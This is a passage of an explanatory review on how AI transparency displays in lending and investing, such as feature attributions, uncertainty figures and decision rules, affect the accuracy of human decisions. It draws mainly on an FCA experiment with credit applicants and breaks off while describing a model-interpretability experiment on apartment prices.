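# How the design of AI transparency affects the quality of financial decisions

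## What an AI adviser can show, and how a decision is judged

Banks, lenders and investment platforms use AI systems to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, whether a card payment looks fraudulent, or which fund might suit a saver. In many of these uses, a person still makes the final decision after seeing the AI advice, which is the system's prediction, score or recommendation. Transparency means showing the person more than the advice itself, such as which data went into it, which factors moved the score, how often the system has been right, and who checked the system. To test whether such displays improve financial decisions, researchers have mostly run experiments in which different groups of people see the same cases with different displays.

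Three kinds of people make these decisions. A loan officer or fraud analyst decides about somebody else, often many times a day, and may hold private information, meaning relevant facts the system lacks, such as a letter confirming that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. An investor or saver decides for herself, perhaps with a robo-adviser (an automated service that recommends or manages investments), and the right choice depends partly on her own aims. A credit applicant judges whether the lender's decision about her is wrong, then accepts or challenges it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a study that put 8,860 UK adults in the applicant's position, with five invented applications each.

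*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice across many fields, and 20 of them relied on novices as participants. A result about "loan decisions" may therefore come from crowd workers who have never approved a loan.

### What can go on the screen

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) catalogues what experimenters had shown people alongside a prediction. Seven kinds of display matter for finance, and the table gives an example of each for one invented loan application.

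| Display | What the person might see |
|---|---|
| Data used | Income £32,000 (from the application form); one debt collection in the last 24 months (from a credit agency); card balance at 70% of the limit |
| Feature attribution | Debt collection +0.10; card use +0.05; income −0.04 |
| Decision rule | Decline if the predicted default risk is above 0.20 |
| Uncertainty display | 23% chance of default, or just "high risk" |
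| Track record | Right in 80 of 100 test cases |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph weighing the recent debt collection against the applicant's income |
| Human involvement | "A credit manager has reviewed this recommendation" |

These displays reveal different things, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of transparency. The data-centric version in the experiment by Belton and colleagues listed every input available to the algorithm, including those it ignored, with the source of each and the average among past applicants. Their features-based version listed only the inputs the algorithm used, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. Readers of the second list learn more about how the algorithm works but can't see which inputs it ignored. Two other versions combined elements of both, and one of them added the exact decision rule.

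A model's track record is usually its accuracy on test cases that the developers held back when they built it. Lai and colleagues point out that accuracy in use can differ from this figure when the new cases are unlike the old ones. Their 2021 survey lists only four studies with explanations written in ordinary sentences. Language models have since made such explanations easy to produce, and many customers now see them first, but few of the older experiments tested them.

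The probabilities in an uncertainty display are well calibrated if they match how often the event occurs. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 23% default risk to each applicant in a large group, about 23 in every 100 of them will default. Nobody can check this on a single loan. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful to a lender. If 12% of all applicants default, a model that assigns 12% to everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the lender choose among them. Lai and colleagues warn that some deep learning models produce overconfident probabilities, and that researchers had paid little attention to whether people can understand the figures.

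A lender can also show a coarsened signal, which is a score reduced to a few categories, such as above or below a threshold. The label "high risk" does not show whether the applicant's score is 0.21 or 0.60.

### How feature attribution works

Suppose a model's average predicted default risk across past applicants is 0.12, and its prediction for one applicant is 0.23. An additive feature attribution divides the gap of 0.11 among her inputs:

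0.12 (average) + 0.10 (recent debt collection) + 0.05 (card use) − 0.04 (income) = 0.23

Two widely used methods produce figures of this sort. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Because an input's effect can depend on when it is added, SHAP averages over all possible orders. In the invented case, the debt collection might add 0.08 before card use is known and 0.12 after, because the model scores the combination as worse than the sum of its parts. The average is 0.10. Card use might add 0.03 before the debt collection and 0.07 after it, so its share is 0.05.

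LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. It presents the weights as the explanation. The sum only approximates the model for applications similar to this one, so LIME's figures may not add up exactly to 0.23.

Both methods describe the model, not the borrower's actual situation. The +0.10 means that the prediction goes up when a debt collection is on file. It does not show that the collection is really hers, that it actually makes default more likely, or that 0.23 is a sensible number. The averaging also hides the interaction, so a loan officer who sees +0.10 and +0.05 cannot tell that the two inputs together drove much of the score. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome needs a counterfactual explanation instead,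 such as "with £10,000 more income, the lender would have approved the loan".

### Following the advice and deciding well

Reliance is how far the final decision follows the AI advice, whether or not the advice is right. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. An override is a final decision that departs from the advice. Decision quality is how good the final decision is by a stated standard. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality, and simple arithmetic shows the damage this can do.

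In a hypothetical example, three officers see the same AI advice on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the advice is right in 80 of them. With only two options, overriding wrong advice always produces a right decision.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 76 | 16 | 92 | 4 | 80 |
| Officer B | 79 | 19 | 98 | 1 | 80 |
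| Officer C | 76 | 10 | 86 | 10 | 86 |

A and B reach the same accuracy, though B follows the system almost every time. C follows it least and is the most accurate. An officer's final score is 80, the number of correct recommendations, minus the correct recommendations she overrides, plus the wrong ones she overrides. Overriding therefore raises the score only if more than half of the overrides are correct. A makes four good overrides and four bad ones, so her extra thinking leaves the score at 80, the same as if she had accepted every recommendation. C makes ten good overrides and four bad ones, which raises her score to 86.

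How often a person follows an AI's advice is therefore a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two times in three and a person follows it two times in three. The person's final accuracy can then be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

Conversely, accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. If officers cannot tell good advice from bad, each recommendation they follow has an 80% chance of being right, while overriding it has a 20% chance. Each extra recommendation they follow therefore raises their expected number of correct decisions by 0.6. A display that only made them more compliant would raise accuracy, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy might report that the explanation had improved their judgement. Schoeffer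 and colleagues make this point about explanations in general.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside finance, adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

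Trust is an even less direct measure of decision quality. It is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and people can follow a system they distrust because they are short of time. Neither more trust nor more frequent following of advice is evidence of better decisions. Self-reported confidence is no more reliable, since Belton and colleagues found it was higher in the groups that judged worse.

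To separate influence from mere agreement, most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people to decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. An officer who meant to decline anyway has not relied on a recommendation to decline. From the two answers researchers compute a switch fraction, the share of initial answers that people change to match the advice, or, for numerical estimates, the weight of advice:

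weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

An investor who first expects a 4% return, sees an AI forecast of 8% and settles on 5% has a weight of advice of 0.25. Neither measure shows whether changing the answer was wise. The two-step procedure may also make people cling to their first answer, and it does not always match practice, since real loan officers often see the score before forming their own view.

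Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definitions of over- and under-reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. A fourth officer might follow 70 right and 15 wrong recommendations and end with 75 right decisions. She would have done better to follow the system every time, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But 15 of her 25 errors came from accepting wrong advice, which the standard count records as over-reliance. The count also ignores what she could have known at the time, and gives a mistake on a near toss-up the same weight as an obvious one.

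Their alternative compares a person's expected payoff with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It splits the shortfall into a loss from following the AI's advice too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. This seems the better definition in principle, but it is harder to use in an experiment because researchers need the person's initial judgement and a payoff for every outcome. Most studies still count right and wrong decisions.

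### What counts as a good decision

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is the most common measure of quality. It counts all mistakes equally, although some cost lenders more than others. Suppose a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default loses £4,000. Wrongly accepting ten defaulters then costs £40,000, while wrongly refusing ten good customers costs £10,000 in lost earnings. With these figures, lending breaks even at a default risk of 20%, which could be the basis for a rule like the one in the first table. Studies may therefore report the two error rates separately, or report profit or investment returns.

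When people state a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened (counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0). An officer who puts the chance of default at 0.23 scores 0.05 if the applicant repays and 0.59 if she defaults. Lower is better in this form, though some studies subtract the result from one so that higher is better. Researchers can also judge investors without a forecast, by whether they avoid a dominated option, such as a fund that tracks the same index as another and differs only in charging higher fees.

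Most of these measures need a known right answer, which is hard to establish in finance because outcomes depend partly on chance. If 100 applicants each have a true default risk of 23%, about 77 will repay, so a lender who declines them all will seem to have been wrong about 77 of them. But declining them is the better decision, because lending to the whole group would earn about £77,000 from those who repay and lose about £92,000 from those who default. An investor can likewise choose sensibly and have a bad year.

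Worse, outcomes are missing for declined applicants, because a lender learns whether an applicant repays only after lending to her. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes this "selective labels" problem, in which any evaluation against observed outcomes is biased because those outcomes exist only for accepted cases. If an officer overrides a recommendation to decline, the loan's later history gives some evidence of whether she was right. If she overrides a recommendation to lend, there is no loan and therefore no repayment history to check. A bank therefore cannot fill in the table of officers above from its own records. The gap also affects the track record on the screen, because lenders build and test scoring models on previously accepted applicants, who give only a partial picture of the people applying, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling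 Bias*.

Lenders try to fill the gap by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) mentions credit bureau scores and the applicant's record on an earlier loan as stand-ins for the missing outcomes. These estimates rest on assumptions, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls their practical benefit questionable, because in the most relevant case the inference depends entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test it. Another method is to compare strict and lenient loan officers, since the lenient ones lend to some people the strict ones would refuse, but this works only where both see similar applicants.

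Experimenters can instead use old loans with known outcomes, which leaves out everyone the lender refused, or set the standard themselves. Belton and colleagues set their own standard by building a simple decision tree from credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a scheduled payment within 12 months. They counted a lending decision as correct if it matched the tree's prediction. They acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria, of which the risk of missed payments is probably only one. A participant could therefore be marked wrong for a decision that a real bank would make.

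## Four views of what people should be shown

Researchers, regulators and campaigners disagree about which of these displays banks and advisers should use. Some would show people the reasons behind a score so that they can catch its mistakes. Others would show fewer reasons, because reading them takes effort and can lead people to agree with the score too easily. Some economists and computer scientists would design the display to prevent the errors people make with any kind of advice. Lawyers and rights groups argue that applicants have a right to an explanation even if it doesn't make anyone's decisions more accurate. These positions overlap, and some of the studies below support more than one of them.

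### Show the reasons

A score on its own gives a loan officer little to check. The invented applicant from the previous section had a predicted default risk of 0.23, above the lender's cut-off of 0.20. If the officer learns that the debt collection on her file belongs to somebody with the same name, he can't tell from the score alone whether the error matters, since the 0.23 might have come mostly from other inputs. The feature attribution for the collection is +0.10, and subtracting it leaves about 0.13, well under the cut-off. This estimate is rough, because the collection interacts with card use and a clean record would itself lower the score, but the error is big enough to change the decision.

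Reasons also help an officer avoid counting a fact twice. If he knows that the applicant has just had a pay rise, he should lower his estimate of her risk only if the model is still using her old salary. He could check this in a list of the data the model used.

Tian Lu, who studies information systems at Arizona State University, makes this case from field experiments with people who evaluate loan applications. He says in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the algorithm was already very accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but it made their overrides more selective.

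According to *The Power of Disagreement*, which reports the experiment, "algorithm self-contradiction", meaning conflict between the algorithm's own signals, helped evaluators disagree at the right time. For example, an officer might see a recommendation to decline next to a list of factors that mostly favour the applicant, a conflict that the score alone would not reveal.

*1 + 1 > 2?*, a study with a large Asian microloan company, describes a less direct way for explanations to help people correct the machine's mistakes. Explanations drew evaluators' attention to features they had not considered, and evaluators connected these with other details they had overlooked in the file, some of which could correct the mistake. On this account, an explanation can help without containing the error, as long as it sends the reader back to the file. This happened only when evaluators had both a lot of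 information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. Neither alone improved on what the machine achieved by itself.

The clearest demonstration of the mechanism comes from outside finance. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the defect seemed to be. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on faultless and defective products, averaged 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Without taking longer, workers with the heatmap followed more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6% against 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9% against 86.4%).

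The same researchers then ran a similar test with 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The heatmap again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. This time, the radiologists who saw it overruled fewer of the wrong predictions (50.8%, compared with 57.7% for those who didn't), so the improvement came from following correct advice more often. A plausible reason for the difference is that knowing where to look makes it easy to confirm a missing component but not a faint shadow on a lung. Checking a prediction is harder still for a loan officer, because nothing in an application directly shows whether the borrower will default.

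The argument is also weaker if the person has nothing to add. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, which is hard to record in a standard data field, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the shop. They added less when they were tired, averse to algorithms, or had interests that differed from the lender's. These patterns come from one company's records, not an experiment, but they fit the idea that officers add value mainly through information the model lacks.

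### Show fewer reasons

The argument for showing fewer reasons is that an explanation changes how readers use their time and attention, and that the change can be for the worse. Nobody cited here defends secrecy for its own sake.

One drawback is that people have more to read. In an early set of experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate flat prices with help from a model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information in front of them. Belton and colleagues cite this result in their study of credit applicants and suggest that something similar may explain part of their own findings, because an incorrect entry is easier to spot in a short list than in a long one.

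Belton and colleagues also suggest that people who see how an algorithm reached its decision may check whether it followed its own logic instead of asking whether the logic is any good. An applicant who reads "decline if the predicted default risk is above 0.20" next to her score of 0.23 can quickly confirm that the lender applied the rule. This feels like judging the decision, but she has not asked whether an old debt collection should count for so much. In the FCA experiment, adding the exact rule made people worse at spotting wrong decisions. The researchers call both suggestions hypotheses, because they did not design the experiment to find out why the displays had these effects.

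An explanation can also affect whether a person gives way when they disagree with an AI. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Decision-Makers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model in which such disagreements have two possible causes. The AI may have detected a feature of the case that the person missed, or both may have seen the same feature and interpreted it differently. In the model, people give way more readily if they think they missed something.

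Suppose a loan officer wants to approve a loan and the AI recommends declining it. If the explanation says that the applicant changed jobs recently, and the officer had already noticed this and thought it harmless, he learns that he and the AI interpret the same fact differently. He may well keep to his own view. Without the explanation, he has to consider that the AI may have found something he missed, so he is more likely to follow its recommendation. If the AI is usually right when they disagree, he will make better decisions without the explanation.

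Li and colleagues show that making an AI uninterpretable can increase its power to persuade. It can also improve accuracy when decision-makers have career concerns, meaning they care how competent they look. That might matter in a bank, where an officer may resist advice that implies he misread the file. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice.

Supporters of this view disagree about how explanations affect people. The hypothesis about rule-checking implies that explanations make people too compliant, whereas in the model by Li and colleagues they can make people too stubborn. Both are arguments for showing less, but they suit different situations. A bank with a very accurate model might gain by withholding the reasons if its officers override the model too often. If the main danger is that applicants accept a wrong refusal, withholding the reasons might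 help by leaving them sceptical rather than by making them trust the system more.

### Show how sure the system is, in a usable form

People who decide with AI advice mostly need to know when to follow it, and an uncertainty display shows this more directly than a list of factors does. Suppose the hypothetical system that is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases is right 95% of the time in 50 of them and 65% of the time in the other 50, and that an officer working alone would be right 75% of the time in both groups. If she follows the system everywhere, she can expect 80 correct decisions. If she follows it only in the group where it is more reliable and uses her own judgement in the other, she can expect 85. To do this, she needs accurate confidence figures and the ability to act on them, but no explanation of individual scores.

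People can misjudge how much to rely on an algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, summarises earlier work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more useful and too little when it is less useful. Always averaging their own judgement with the algorithm's would produce this pattern.

A loan officer might put the risk of default at 10%, see that the AI puts it at 30%, and settle on 20%. If her figure was only a hunch, she should have moved most of the way to 30%. If it came from a letter confirming the applicant's new job, which the AI has not seen, she should have stayed close to 10%. Her estimate of 20% is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second. A display that made her trust the AI more in every case would correct the first error but worsen the second.

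Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, therefore propose taking such errors as given and choosing the display to account for them. They first consider letting a bank's model decide some cases alone, but this doesn't help where a person must make the final decision, for example because of legal liability. They also consider training the bank's staff to reason better with probabilities, but most of the research they review finds that training does little unless it is very extensive, and that it helps only with the subject taught.

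Dreyfuss and Hoong favour showing loan officers a coarse signal with a single, well-chosen threshold, which gives them less opportunity to talk themselves out of good advice in cases near the threshold. In their experiment, 150 loan specialists decided more accurately with such a signal than with the full probability. They stress that this involves no deception and leaves the final decision with the officer. The bank also doesn't need to know which bias its staff have.

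A system can go further and withhold advice that would not help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built one that gives advice only when it expects the person to benefit. It tended to give advice when its assessment was more accurate than the person's first estimate, and people responded more to advice that came only some of the time. To copy this, a bank would need enough data on its officers to predict when they make mistakes.

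The drawback of designing around people's errors is that the designer has to decide what information they can do without. A category hides how close an applicant is to the cutoff, which an officer would want to know if she had an extra fact to weigh. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the specialists' own reading of the file added nothing to what the AI score already predicted, so she would have had no such fact. They argue that this is increasingly normal, and point to lenders whose models use hundreds of variables, more than any single underwriter sees. The small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied is evidence that it isn't yet true everywhere. This dispute probably depends more on how much private information people hold than on how explanations are designed.

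### Explain because applicants have a right to know

So far, displays have been judged by whether they lead to better decisions. Many lawyers think the main reason to make lenders explain their decisions is that people can then contest them, and lenders are easier to hold to account. A refusal can decide whether somebody buys a home or keeps a business open, and the applicant can't contest it without knowing what it was based on.

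Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate several strands of this argument. Explanations respect the autonomy and dignity of the person affected, show her what she could change to get a different result, and let the public debate whether the rules are justified. Selbst and Barocas think most explanations fall short on the last of these. For example, a lender might disclose that it marks down people who apply after midnight. People can understand that rule without being able to tell why it exists or whether it is fair. Selbst and Barocas argue that people need to know how and why the lender built the model as it did to judge this, and a description of the model alone doesn't include that information.

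The law already requires a good deal of explanation, though the details vary.

**European Union.** Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies when a firm bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

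The European Union has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the obligations for Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. It is less clear whether applicants can already use Article 86. The law firm Steptoe describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes to the Act without mentioning Article 86. That suggests the right has applied since August 2026. But the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections, so a lender could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. The digital rights network EDRi objects to the whole postponement in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), blaming pressure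 from industry and Germany, among others, and complaining that people will wait longer for important safeguards.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives European applicants rights when decisions are automated. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on these rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must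 give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

**United States.** Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, so American regulators accepted a version of the attention argument long before anybody tested it on AI. The commentary also says that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

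**United Kingdom.** Belton and colleagues explain that the FCA's rules do not directly address the explainability of AI. But the Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how firms treat retail customers, requires firms to give customers the information they need to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must also test their communications and monitor whether these support good outcomes.

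The EU and US rules mostly specify what a firm must tell people, while the UK rule is about whether the information helps them. If a British lender found that its explanations led customers to accept wrong refusals, it would have a regulatory reason to rewrite the explanations. A US lender with the same finding would still have to send customers its reasons for refusing them, but it could word those reasons differently.

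The view that people have a right to an explanation rests partly on respect and public accountability, so evidence about accuracy cannot refute it. Such evidence is relevant to the claim that explanations help people contest decisions. If applicants who receive explanations challenge fewer wrong refusals than those who do not, a legal right to explanations in that form may work against them. Supporters could fairly reply that this is a reason to write better explanations, and that journalists and regulators can still use explanations that customers misunderstand.

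### Questions of fact that divide them

A bank can take different positions for different people. For example, it could show its officers a simple category and send full reasons to the applicants they turn down. Experiments can help it judge whether that would be wise.

*Do explanations expose errors?* If explanations help people find faults, people who see them should catch more wrong decisions. The type of fault probably matters a great deal. An applicant can recognise a wrong income figure because she knows her own income, but she needs her own view of what makes a borrower reliable to notice that a model ignores something important. Loan officers and fraud analysts have more practice at this, so results from applicants may not apply to them.

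An overall rise in reliance doesn't show whether explanations make people follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations raised the share of correct recommendations people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People did not correct measurably fewer wrong recommendations when they saw explanations, although the experiment could have missed a small increase in over-reliance.

*Do uncertainty displays work?* The example with 85 correct decisions assumed that the officer would know how to use a confidence figure. If real officers ignore these figures or overreact to them, a category might serve them better, even though it contains less information. Which display works better probably depends on how much information officers have that the system lacks.

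An explanation can correct mistakes or mislead people only if they read it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied participants acting as loan officers, whose bonuses depended on repayment. They wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. Most experiments show the explanation whether or not anyone asks for it, so they may overstate both its benefits and its harms in ordinary use.

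*Does disclosure protect people who take financial advice?* A saver who asks a chatbot about her pension may see a page of reasoning, a label saying that the advice came from an AI, or a note that an expert approved it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that such disclosures make people appropriately cautious, as regulators and firms might hope. When 285 US adults judged advice on eight financial decisions, writing style affected their view of the message and its safety more than anything else the researchers varied, including the label saying who had written it. However, the participants were only rating advice and had none of their own money at stake.

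## Can consumers spot a wrong credit decision when it is explained?

Consumers can usually spot a wrong credit decision if the lender has a fact about them wrong. They do much less well if the facts are right but the algorithm has weighed those facts badly, and telling consumers more about how the algorithm works can make this worse. The main evidence is the FCA experiment of February 2025, in which Belton and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five invented credit card applications.

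### The five applications

The researchers recruited participants from Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned about 2,200 people to each of four types of explanation. Everyone saw the same five applications in random order. For each application, they read a profile, which they had to treat as a true description of themselves, and then a message from the lender giving the result and explaining how an algorithm had helped to reach it. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and then picked a reason from a list. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

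The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages. The data-centric explanation, which served as the control, was a table with six rows: recent debt collections, recent late payments, the share of credit already paid off, the share of the credit limit in use, annual income and total card limit. Its columns included the past applicants' average and the source. The features-based table kept only the rows the algorithm had used, and replaced the average and source with each row's importance and effect. The combination table had all of these columns, and the last version added the decision rule underneath.

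The algorithm was a small decision tree that used only one item for three of the four refusals. In those cases, the features-based table had one row, while the control table had six.

Two of the five decisions were correct. The lender accepted an applicant with a clean record, and refused one who had four recent debt collections, an income of £21,117 and a card balance at 96% of the limit. The researchers designed the other three decisions, all refusals, to be wrong:

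- In the *false-data* case, the lender's message listed one debt collection, but the profile showed none. All the other figures in the message matched those of the accepted applicant, so the false entry alone caused the refusal.
- In the *one-factor* case, the debt collection was real. The algorithm refused the applicant because of it and ignored everything else, including an income of £180,000 and a card balance at only 11% of the limit.
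- In the *missing-factor* case, the algorithm considered four items, among them a late payment and a card balance at 80% of the limit. It never considered the applicant's income, which was £280,000.

Participants could check only the false-data case directly, by comparing a number in the message with the same number in the profile. In the other two cases, all the numbers were right and the algorithm had followed its rule. To challenge those refusals, participants had to decide for themselves that someone earning £180,000 is probably a safe credit card customer despite one debt collection.

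### What people caught

The table shows the share of the control group who judged each application correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the share was in the other groups.

| Application | Data-centric (control) | Features-based | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
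| False data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| One factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Missing factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The small differences on the two correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The 2-point gains on false data are statistically significant, as are all the losses on the one-factor and missing-factor cases. Age and sex did not noticeably affect how people responded to the explanations.

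The two combination groups give the clearest test of the decision rule's effect, because their messages differed only in whether they included it. Adding the rule, which the lender had applied faithfully, made people less likely to challenge a wrong refusal. Correct challenges fell from 71% to 59% in the one-factor case, from 36% to 31% in the missing-factor case, and from 95% to 93% in the false-data case. The rule had no measurable effect on how well people recognised correct decisions.

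These figures count a challenge as correct whatever the reason behind it, even though the message told applicants that the lender would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason. The annex also reports whether people who rightly challenged a decision picked the right reason. In the false-data case, 69% of challengers in the control group said that the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 80% in the features-based group. Multiplying these by the shares who challenged shows that about 64% of the control group and 75% of the features-based group both challenged the decision and picked the right reason. By this measure, the benefit of the shorter list is about 11 points, compared with 2 points in the table.

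By the same calculation, the harm looks worse in the missing-factor case. About 31% of the control group challenged the refusal and said that the algorithm had left out something important, but only about 16% of the features-based group did. In the one-factor case, few people in any group picked the intended reason, that the algorithm relied too heavily on one piece of information. Most said that it had failed to consider something relevant. The FCA annex attributes this to the similarity of the two answers, which seems fair because both describe what went wrong.

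A features-based list therefore helps consumers spot a false entry but is poor at exposing a bad rule. Of the four versions, it is also the most similar to the list of principal reasons that US lenders give to people they refuse.

### People preferred the explanations that served them worse

Among participants who saw the rule, 78% agreed that they had enough information about how the lender made the decision, compared with 62% of the control group. However, the group that saw the rule judged 75% of the applications correctly, compared with 82% for the control group. In the control group, 72% felt confident about challenging a decision, and this share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other three groups.

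Belton and colleagues interpret this as a gap between how well people think they can judge decisions and how well they actually do. The evidence about confidence is weaker than it sounds because, according to the annex, the question was how confident people would feel disagreeing with an algorithm-assisted decision *if they thought it was wrong*. An assertive person could answer "very confident" without believing she is good at finding mistakes. The result on sufficiency is harder to dismiss. A lender that chose its refusal letter by asking customers which version told them enough would probably pick the one with the rule.

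The explanations helped people understand which factors affected the algorithm's decisions. When asked which change to a profile would be most likely to win approval, 83% to 85% of people in the groups that saw explanations correctly chose fewer debt collections, compared with 67% of the control group. Yet they were less likely to object when the algorithm made a wrong decision, so a test of whether customers understand an explanation would not have revealed the problem.

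On another question, the rule seems to have misled people. Every message said that the tool didn't make decisions on its own, but only 46% of the control group understood that it flagged risky applications for a person to review. In the group that saw the rule, about 34% did. This is probably because the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application, which sounds automatic.

### Two hypotheses about why

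The *salience of errors* hypothesis is that a mistake is easier to see when there is less to read. It fits the false-data case, where the features-based group had to check one row and the control group six. Belton and colleagues point out that this advantage could reverse if the algorithm used more inputs. That could happen with the combination table, which has six columns to the control table's four. The features-based table can never be longer than the control table, because it also has four columns and lists only the inputs used.

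The *confirmatory information* hypothesis is meant to explain the one-factor and missing-factor cases. It proposes that people accept the algorithm's rule without judging whether it is sound, and check only whether the algorithm followed it.

The experiment tested neither idea. To test salience, the researchers would have had to vary the table's length while keeping its content equally useful. To test the other hypothesis, they could have asked some participants whether the rule was sensible before showing them the result.

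The control group may owe part of its lead simply to a message that drew attention to what the algorithm had neglected, rather than to being spared the algorithm's logic. In the one-factor case, the control table put the applicant's £180,000 income right next to the average of £43,166. The other groups could find the income in the profile, but their explanations left it out because the algorithm had ignored it. The control message also said that the algorithm did not always consider all the information in the table, which nearly gives away the answer in the missing-factor case.

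This can't account for the harm from adding the rule, since neither combination version listed the income. The amount of reading doesn't explain that harm very well either. The rule reduced correct challenges by about a sixth in the one-factor case, where it was a single short condition, and by about a seventh in the missing-factor case, where it was a complicated set of four conditions. If reading were the main difficulty, the longer rule should have done more damage. The comparison is rough because the two cases differ in other ways, but it slightly favours the confirmatory hypothesis.

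### The apartment-price experiments

Earlier experiments had found that people can miss more mistakes when they see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version published in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model.

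The main groups saw the same flats and the same predictions, but only some of them could see the formula behind the predictions. The model used either two facts about each flat or eight. The version with two was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

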